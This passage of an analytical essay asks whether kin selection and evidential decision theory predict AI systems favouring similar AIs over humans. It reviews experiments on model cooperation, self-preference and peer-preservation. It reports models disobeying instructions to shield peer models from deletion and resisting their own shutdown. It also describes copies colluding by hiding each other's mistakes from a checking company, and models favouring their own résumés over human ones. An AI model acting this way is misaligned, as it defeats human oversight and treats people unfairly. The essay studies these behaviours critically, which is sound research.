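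To predict which traits spread among AIs when humans can't carry those traits, we should take the average over the competing AIs. Humans still matter, because they decide which models to copy and because AIs can take work and resources from them. These effects belong in the costs and benefits. For example, if people stop using a model that harms them, the copies it loses are part of the cost of harming them.

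This second answer seems right at present for most traits that come from a model's weights. Hamilton's rule then doesn't support Hendrycks's claim that AIs will favour one another as kin, except among AIs that are especially likely to share the trait. If developers let AI systems choose successors, a model that harmed people might no longer lose copies as a result. Selection could then much more strongly favour taking from humans, but two models from rival developers would be no more closely related than before.

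## When does absolute similarity matter instead?

Hamilton's rule predicts which inherited traits will spread over many rounds of copying. But an AI agent that meets another also has to decide what to do now, and it may realise that the other agent will probably make the same choice. Two such agents can cooperate because they are alike, regardless of how similar they are to anyone else and even if natural selection has never acted on them.

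### The prisoner's dilemma between two copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect before learning what the other has done. Suppose a player's points are:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each player starts with 1 point. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Defecting therefore leaves a player one point better off whatever the other player does, so it is the right choice in standard game theory. But if both players defect, they end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

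Now suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program, so they always give the same output when they receive the same input, as they do here. *Can you control the past?*, an essay on decision theory, uses this as its main example. The copies can't make different choices, so either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or neither does and they get 1 point each. A copy that knows this seems to have a good reason to cooperate.

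This reason doesn't depend on any other agents. It is the same whether the two copies are surrounded by very different AI systems or every AI system in the world is identical to them, even though their relatedness is undefined in the second case.

Cooperation does have to make the copies better off in total. If five copies compete for one prize, and each can give up some of its own chance of winning to raise another's, exactly one copy still wins, so they gain nothing by all helping.

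Two models with the same weights can still make different choices, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) add in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that exact copies would also need the same instructions and surrounding software, which is rare in practice.

### An evidential version of Hamilton's rule

Agents that aren't exact copies may still expect to choose alike. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other agent will do. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the agent expects

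if it cooperates: baseline − c + b × P(other cooperates | I do)

if it defects: baseline + b × P(other cooperates | I do not)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Cooperating is better when

b × e > c, where e = P(other cooperates | I do) − P(other cooperates | I do not)

For two exact copies, e is 1 − 0 = 1, so they should cooperate whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with e in place of r. The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed the connection. His paper *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) argues that Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational choice, set out in *The Logic of Decision*, provides the right framework for evolution when individuals don't meet at random. We then have to calculate a strategy's average fitness from the partners its users actually meet, not from the proportions in the whole population. Jeffrey's formula for expected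 utility similarly uses probabilities that depend on the agent's choice.

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives Hamilton's rule this way. Relatedness is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. This difference was 1/2 for the sixteen animals in the earlier example. An agent also has an e of 1/2 if it expects another agent to cooperate with probability 3/4 when it cooperates itself and 1/4 when it doesn't. In both cases, cooperation is favored only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

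For the animals, though, the probabilities are proportions of real pairs, so relatedness is undefined if all the animals cooperate. An undecided agent only has to regard both choices as possible. It can work out what its copy would do if the agent defected, even if no copy ever defects, so copies can have an e of 1 in a world where all AI systems are identical.

But e also subtracts a baseline, which is what the other agent would probably do if this one chose differently. The average similarity of competitors doesn't affect e. Suppose two models each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same choice about 90% of the time, yet e is 0 because neither model's choice is evidence about the other's. Similarly, agreement on easy exam questions can mislead us about how similar models' mistakes are.

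### The causal objection

Many philosophers think the evidential argument for cooperating is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theory takes the dependence of outcomes on acts to be causal and not merely evidential. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting gains a point whatever the other copy does, so a causal reasoner defects even against its exact copy.

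Acting on correlations can be foolish. People who carry umbrellas in the morning often have wet gardens by the evening, but leaving the umbrella at home won't keep the garden dry. An evidential reasoner can usually avoid this error, because someone who has seen the weather forecast learns nothing more about the rain from their own umbrella. An agent facing an exact copy of itself may have no equivalent of the forecast, because it may have no way to find out what its program will do except by running it, and running it is how the agent decides. The evidential argument for cooperating seems persuasive here, since cooperating copies always end up with more than defecting ones. It is much less persuasive for agents that have only agreed often in the past.

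This dispute matters for explaining why a gene for helping spreads, but not for natural selection itself, which works on correlations between partners whatever their cause. *Hamilton meets causal decision theory* (Martens, 2019) compares two mathematically equivalent methods: direct fitness, which adds up the help an individual receives, and inclusive fitness, which counts what an individual's behaviour does to others. Martens argues that direct fitness is ambiguous about causes, and that only inclusive fitness separates them properly, because its structure resembles that of causal decision theory. Carrying a gene for helping doesn't cause a partner to help, even if the two are correlated.

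A causal reasoner can still follow Hamilton's rule if it values each of the other player's points at a fraction r of its own, much as Rosseau and colleagues' agents did. An evidential reasoner can be completely selfish and still cooperate, because it expects to receive the benefit b.

Caring and evidence can lead to different choices when costs and benefits aren't additive. Skyrms gives an example with clones in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones always match, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. But a player that values its clone's points as much as its own, and expects the clone to cooperate, prefers to defect, because the total is then 7 + 1 = 8 instead of 3 + 3 = 6. Skyrms shows that the method Hamilton suggested in 1971 for solving such games, adding a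 fraction r of the partner's payoff to each player's own, can therefore give the wrong answer.

### Cooperating with similar policies

Similarity can also lead to cooperation that a causal reasoner would accept, if a player's decision affects how similar it appears to the other player. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse games in which each player submits a policy, a program that chooses for it. Before choosing, each policy receives a number measuring how different the two policies are. It cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold and defects otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues call this similarity-based cooperation.

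In the main example, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 3, and two cooperators get 3 each while two defectors get 1 each. The difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds. Each policy receives this gap plus a random error, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first policy cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates half the time.

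If both players set their thresholds at 1, both policies always cooperate. The next table shows what happens if one player then changes its threshold.

| Player's new threshold | How often its policy cooperates | How often the other policy cooperates | Player's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
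| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Lowering the threshold saves the player the cost of cooperating, but it also makes the policies less alike, so the other policy defects more often. For small changes, the other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own. The player therefore loses b/2 for each c it saves, and cooperation is stable if b/2 is at least c. The same condition applies to helping a full sibling, although here the one-half comes from the design of the signal.

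More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues let the error range from 0 to some maximum and require the benefit to be at least twice the cost. The thresholds are then in equilibrium in two cases. Either both are 0 or lower, so both policies always defect, or they are equal, above 0 and no higher than the maximum error. Similarity therefore makes full cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two thresholds of 0.5 in the example above are also an equilibrium, and there each policy cooperates only half the time.

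The shape of the error distribution matters too. If the errors follow a bell curve and the benefit is exactly twice the cost, neither threshold can be above the curve's peak in equilibrium, so each policy cooperates at most half the time, even with an exact copy.

With a suitable measure of difference, policies can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. When the benefit is twice the cost, for example, one player might always cooperate and the other only two-thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the game is symmetric, its effects are additive and the measure meets a few conditions, such as treating copies as the least different.

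Finding these equilibria can be hard. Two policies that started out random and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. But when Oesterheld and colleagues first trained policies to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies, the policies then learned to cooperate part of the time.

The players also need a signal they can trust. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could provide it, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code.

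### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate when told that another agent is similar to them. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first table. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each level.

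When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%.

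The six models' behaviour is roughly what the evidential rule predicts, though the prediction depends on what a similarity of s means. The models that calculated expected points usually assumed that the other agent would copy their choice with probability s and otherwise defect. Then e equals s, and they should cooperate above 50%. A few assumed that an agent that didn't match them would do the opposite. Then e is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, and they should cooperate only above 75%. One of Claude's answers at 80% seems to use the second reading, since it compares 1.6 expected points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting.

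Kundu and colleagues also raised the benefit from twice the cost to five or ten times the cost. Under the first reading, models should then start cooperating at 20% or 10% similarity instead of 50%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did reach almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which shouldn't matter, made little difference.

The models did worse in a game with three players. Each could contribute a point to a pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally. The theory again predicts cooperation when similarity is above 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Only Gemini contributed often when similarity was 60% or higher.

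Another language model classified the reasons the players gave. Maximising their own points was important at every level of similarity, and they rarely cited maximising everyone's points. The more similar the players were, the more often they mentioned reasoning alike. This suggests that the models weren't cooperating out of concern for similar agents, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

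GPT-5.4 mini reasoned more like a causal decision theorist. In one answer at 100% similarity, it noted that defecting is better whatever the other player does and concluded that both players would defect. Less capable models may be more likely to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

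### Do the models check what the score means?

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other agent will play this game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models notice this by telling them where the score came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, expert-level exam questions and earlier rounds of the same game. In two further conditions, the score compared coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent.

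The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when it came from random numbers. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched completely. Cooperating because random sequences match is a mistake under both causal and evidential decision theory, since e is 0.

Wording also affected the models' choices more than it should have. When the researchers described the agents as, say, 20% different instead of 80% similar, Claude always defected, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Gemini's choices hardly changed.

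In a last experiment, five of the models played one another with similarity scores based on their real answers to four sets of questions. Two players who always defect get 1 point each, and two who always cooperate get 2 each. The average payoff was 1.73 with similarity scores from moral dilemmas, and 1.02 with scores from the exam questions, on which the models often gave different answers. But when each model judged its similarity to another by reading that model's exam answers and reasoning, the models considered themselves much more alike than their answers were, and the average rose to 1.62.

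The higher average may not reflect good judgement. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the five, and a model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets nothing if GPT-5.4 mini defects. The experiments used mostly small or inexpensive models, and ten answers per condition give only a rough estimate of how often a model cooperates. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a statement about similarity can change what models do, but weaker evidence that models can tell when it should.

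### Telling models that they are playing themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) gave models the other player's name instead of a similarity score. Two models played a game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player therefore lost 0.2 points for each point it contributed, while the other player gained 0.8, so an evidential reasoner should contribute if e is above 1/4. Two copies that always contributed everything would each get 16 points per round, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

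The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. In the first two studies, the claim that it was playing itself was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers also told each model to prioritise the common good, told it to prioritise its own points, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games with each combination of instructions.

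In the first study, believing that they were playing themselves had opposite effects depending on the instructions. When both models were supposed to prioritise the common good, all four contributed less on average, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both were supposed to prioritise their own points, all four contributed more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the selfish models, but its table and conclusion agree on this one.)

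The second study reworded the instructions, stopped reminding models whom they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. Most differences shrank to less than a point, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 generally contributed less when told they were playing themselves. In the third study, four real copies of each model played together. Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this, the reverse of its behaviour in the first study. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

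Evidential reasoning doesn't explain this pattern, since it would lead a model to contribute at least as much to its own copies as to an unknown agent. A model's name may be a poor signal, because a player with the same name could have different instructions or make a different choice. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that models' cooperation depends on whether they expect the other agent to reason as they do, not on whether it is the same model. Repeated play also complicates the interpretation, because a model may contribute in one round to encourage the other player to contribute in the next.

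### When cooperation is bad for everyone else

Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or other third parties. Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each other's work. It rewards a copy for reporting the other's mistakes and penalises the copy that made them. Staying silent is then a form of cooperation, where c is the reward a copy gives up and b is the penalty it spares the other. If the penalty is larger than the reward, two copies that reason evidentially will both stay silent, and the company won't learn about the mistakes.

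They don't need to be kin in Hamilton's sense to do this, and it could happen even if the company used no other AI systems. Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will favour one another over humans could therefore come true without kin selection. But the same rule suggests making the reward for reporting larger than the penalty for being reported. Since e can't be more than 1, even exact copies that care only about their own rewards should then report each other.

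## Do today's language models favour similar systems over humans?

Hendrycks predicts that AIs will favour one another over humans. Researchers have begun to look for this in today's language models, and have found that models often prefer model-written text and sometimes protect another model from shutdown. To see whether similarity explains these results, we have to look at what each study compared.

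### Choosing between human and machine writing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a description of each. A model then read two descriptions of the same item, one by a human and one by a model, and chose between them as if they described different items. For example, it had to recommend one of two products to a client. The prompts didn't identify who had written each description.

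Models might prefer machine-written text because it is better, so the researchers needed a human baseline. Thirteen research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each description, with six assistants judging each type of item. The table shows how often the models and the research assistants chose the item that a model had described.

| Item | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by human assistants |
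|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for the films that GPT-3.5 described. Laurito and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards machine-written text, but they call the human test preliminary.

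The study's method of counting ties may also exaggerate the gap. The human assistants could say that they had no preference, and *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, counted these answers against the machine-written text. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, 114 judgements favoured the model, 100 favoured the human and 35 favoured neither, and the paper reported the model's share as 46%. Without the ties, it would be 53%. If the 2025 paper counted ties the same way, excluding them would noticeably shrink some of its smaller gaps, but the gap for products would remain.

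Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, as GPT-4 did for 73% of films. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first description would choose the machine-written one half the time. This habit can therefore make a preference for machine writing look weaker than it is, but it can't create one.

The earlier version's separate results for each model don't fit the idea that models favour whatever is most like themselves. GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 74% of the time, but it chose GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time. Mixtral, a model from the company Mistral, chose GPT-4's descriptions 95% of the time, more often than GPT-4 itself did (88%). Models in general seem to favour something about GPT-4's writing.

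Laurito and colleagues suggest another possibility, that what looks like a bias against humans could partly be a familiar bias against particular groups of them. Human writing sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which machine writing mostly lacks, and models may disfavour text that contains some of these signs.

### Résumés from the same model

In a 2025 hiring experiment, Xu, Li and Jiang had language models compare their own résumés with ones written by humans or other models. The models consistently preferred their own, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The bias was particularly strong against human-written résumés, at 67% to 82% across the main commercial and open-source models.

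Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. For example, if an applicant with a human-written résumé had a 20% chance, one who used the employer's model would have about a 25% to 32% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

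A model's preference for résumés it wrote itself fits Hendrycks's argument better than a general preference for machine writing would. However, every applicant in this experiment represents a human, so the model's choice decides which human gets an interview. Simple measures aimed at models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than half, which suggests that recognition contributes to it, although these measures might also make a model judge résumés more carefully in general.

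### Preferring whichever model it is told it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested what happens when a model's identity changes but its weights don't. They gave models a list of positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "hate", and asked them to put one of two model names after each word. A score of 100% means a model always matched its own name with the positive words and its rival's with the negative ones, while 50% means no preference.

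On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly preferred their own names, with scores from 87% to 98%. But GPT-4o showed no significant preference when the researchers used its API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. The website apparently gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. Without such instructions, a model may not identify itself correctly. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

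Lehr and colleagues used this confusion to assign identities. They added one line to the instructions, telling each model either its true identity or that it was the other model in the comparison.

| Model and comparison | No identity given | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | not tested | 99% | 56% |
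| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | not tested | 90% | 12% |

The preference followed the assigned identity in three of the four comparisons and nearly disappeared in the fourth. It also appeared when the alternative was a made-up model called Kingo. Preferences between the companies that make the models also reversed with the assigned identity, and that identity affected how models evaluated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

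Telling GPT-4o that it was Gemini didn't make its weights any more similar to Gemini's, yet its preference reversed almost completely. This is strong evidence that the preference doesn't depend on real similarity. A biologist would say that the models were responding to a tag, which in this case anyone can change by typing a sentence.

The word task doesn't compare AIs with humans, though, and favouring a name has no consequences for the model. A model told that it is ChatGPT may just be imitating a product that speaks well of itself. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, found a similar bias involving human groups when they asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of those with further training, favoured the group that "we" referred to and disparaged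 others. Models could have learned this pattern from human writing.

Models don't always favour their own family when they are told who wrote something. In a small 2026 experiment, three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) decided whether to accept a piece of code at once or test it first. Only the name of the code's supposed author changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was most lenient when the name belonged to an OpenAI model. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was most lenient towards Anthropic's models and harshest towards its own family, at least in English. Qwen may be responding to reputations learned from its training data.

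### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested for a more serious kind of favouritism than giving another model a good review. The researchers gave eight models from six developers office tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the models to protect this other model, which the researchers call a peer. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect it. The highest rate was 99% of runs, which isn't typical of the models or tasks.

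Each model had a record of past games with its peer, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected some peers that they recognised as uncooperative. By default, the peer had the same model name as the model doing the task, at every trust score. Shared identity therefore can't explain why models protected cooperative peers more. That difference looks more like reciprocity, or a model's idea of how to treat a good colleague.

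Potter and colleagues also found that models resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present. Kin selection does not obviously explain this, because an animal surrounded by close relatives should, if anything, be more willing to give up its life for them.

The wording of the tasks may matter. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), research from Google DeepMind suggests that prompt wording was responsible for earlier findings that models resist their own shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the work on peers, told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't mention protecting a peer. Even without a direct suggestion, a record of 47 friendly games with the peer could be a strong hint that the scenario calls for protecting it.

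### Replacing the AI with a human employee

An independent replication in 2026 tested what models do when a human is at risk, which helps show whether they favour AIs in particular. It first repeated the original experiment with five of the eight models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different rates when they retested Gemini 3 Flash, so Google may have changed the model.

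The replicators then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The record of past cooperation stayed the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how often the models broke the rules for an AI and for a human. To check that the test models had noticed the change, they had another model read the reports. It classified the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of them.

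The replication's sample size is unclear. Its text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer, but a table in its appendix gives 100 for the replication and 50 for the original study. The text gives 50 more than once, so the table's columns may be swapped.

With either number of runs, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. If a model protects its peer about half the time, the margin of error for the difference between two sets of runs is about 20 percentage points with 50 runs in each set and about 14 with 100. Combining scenarios would narrow these margins, but "no significant difference" still doesn't mean that the models treat AIs and humans equally.

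The two cases are also hard to make equivalent. Losing a job is a different kind of harm from shutdown, and a model may treat one as worse than the other. The model also never had to choose between an AI and a human, since each case involved protecting only one of them against the company's instructions. A model could protect both equally often in separate tests and still favour one when it can't save both.

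Potter's team tested this in a follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. A model has to clear a server and has room to save only one of two files, one with an AI peer's weights and the other with a human partner's research data or personal documents, such as visa papers. The peer and the human have each played 47 rounds of games with the model, and both have a trust score of 9.5. In some runs, models made room for both files, so the researchers added a version intended to prevent this.

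The follow-up's supplement describes this choice but doesn't give the results. Even a clear preference for the peer would be hard to interpret, because deleting the weights might destroy the peer, while the human partner would lose some files and could probably replace some of them. A fairer test would put the same kind of thing at risk for both, such as their records or their place on a project.

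### Four explanations without kin selection

Quality or style is the simplest explanation for the choices between texts. A model may prefer clear, enthusiastic prose whoever wrote it, and GPT-4 may write more of it than people do. This fits GPT-3.5's preference for GPT-4's descriptions over its own. Judgements of quality can also lead a model to favour its own work without recognising it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that judging an answer partly means answering the question yourself. Two copies of a model tend to give the same answer, so each is likely to mark the other's as correct.

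A model might instead recognise its own output and favour it for that reason. The résumé results give this some support, because measures targeting recognition reduced the bias. Lehr and colleagues note that earlier evidence linking recognition to preference is only correlational. A better test would make a model misidentify a rival's text as its own. If recognition matters, the model should then rate the same text higher.

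The third explanation, a response to a label, best fits the experiments with assigned identities. Unlike recognition, it doesn't require the model to detect anything in the text. A label could also contribute to peer-preservation, since the model and its peer normally have the same name. The follow-up's design tests this by giving some peers the name of a rival, open-source or fictional model. But the peer in these experiments is only a file and a written record, so changing its name changes the label and not the similarity between two working systems.

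Finally, models may be reluctant to harm anyone or anything they have a good relationship with. The replication with a human employee fits this explanation better than loyalty to AIs. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions two possible sources of this reluctance. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty and survival from their training data, or their training to avoid harm may have worked too broadly, so that they treat deleting another model as a harm. The follow-up also includes a control that replaces the peer's weights with a customer database, to test whether models avoid deleting anything that looks valuable.

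The replication gives a little evidence about where the behaviour comes from. The replicators tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from different stages of its training. The rates for four kinds of rule-breaking added up to 16.3% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% in the finished model. So the later stages neither created nor removed the behaviour, at least in this model. The replicators couldn't test the base model because it can't use the tools the test requires.

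These explanations can all be true at once, and none requires kin selection. To show that kin selection produced a preference for similar models, researchers would need evidence that earlier models with this preference left more copies because of whom they helped, and none of these studies measured that.

Selection could still act on such a preference later, whatever its origin. If applicants learn that an employer's model favours résumés it wrote, more of them will use that model to write theirs, and its developer may run more copies. The preference could then help the model spread. Biologists wouldn't call it altruism, though, because the model loses nothing by favouring those résumés.

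### An experiment to separate relative from absolute similarity

If we found that models help similar models even when doing so leaves them worse off, we would still need to know whether they respond to absolute similarity or to similarity relative to the other candidates. An experiment could separate these by keeping the same actor and recipient, so that their absolute similarity stays fixed, and changing the other members of the group.

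Suppose the actor can give up 1 point so that a model from another developer gains 4. We'll use the invented similarities from earlier: 0.75 for that recipient, 0.90 for models from the actor's own developer and 0.20 for humans. If the actor weights the recipient's gain by absolute similarity, the gain is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 points to it, more than the 1 it gives up, so it should always help. If it weights the gain by relatedness, which is measured against the other candidates, its choice should depend on who those candidates are.

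| Other candidates | Their average similarity to the actor | Relatedness (R) of the recipient | Helps if absolute similarity matters | Helps if relative similarity matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from the actor's developer | 0.90 | −1.5 | yes | no |
| Models from other developers | 0.75 | 0 | yes | no |
| Humans | 0.20 | 0.69 | yes | yes |

The experiment works only if the other candidates lose nothing when the recipient gains. Suppose they had to supply the three extra points. An actor that weighted everyone by absolute similarity would then count their losses too, and the total would be −1 + 3 − 3 × 0.90 = −0.7 in the first row, −0.25 in the second and +1.4 in the third. The actor would help only when the others were human, as the relative measure also predicts, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the two measures. Patel and colleagues found the same equivalence for natural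 selection.

For the same reason, we can't tell whether an actor uses absolute or relative similarity by asking it to pick one winner from the group. Under either measure, it would choose the outsider over humans but not over models from its own developer.

The recipient shouldn't make any decisions, because otherwise an actor might help it only because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice, as in games against copies. The researchers should also assign names at random, because models respond strongly to them, and make the candidates equally deserving.

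Another problem is that almost anything can look better next to something worse. The researchers could check for this by repeating the experiment with candidates that differ in reliability instead of similarity. If the actor's treatment of a recipient of average reliability changes just as much depending on the other candidates, the effect of similarity may only reflect a general tendency to compare options.

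Even a clear effect of relative similarity wouldn't prove that kin selection had caused it, because a model could learn the same behaviour from text about people. For example, people from neighbouring towns may be rivals at home but friends when they meet abroad.

None of the studies discussed here includes this experiment, which needs to keep the peer the same and change the others. The follow-up on peer-preservation comes close, but it changes the identity of the peer. Xu and colleagues did keep a model's own résumé and change the competing one from a human's to another model's. But the model had to choose between the two résumés, so under either measure we would expect it to prefer its own more strongly when the other was a human's.
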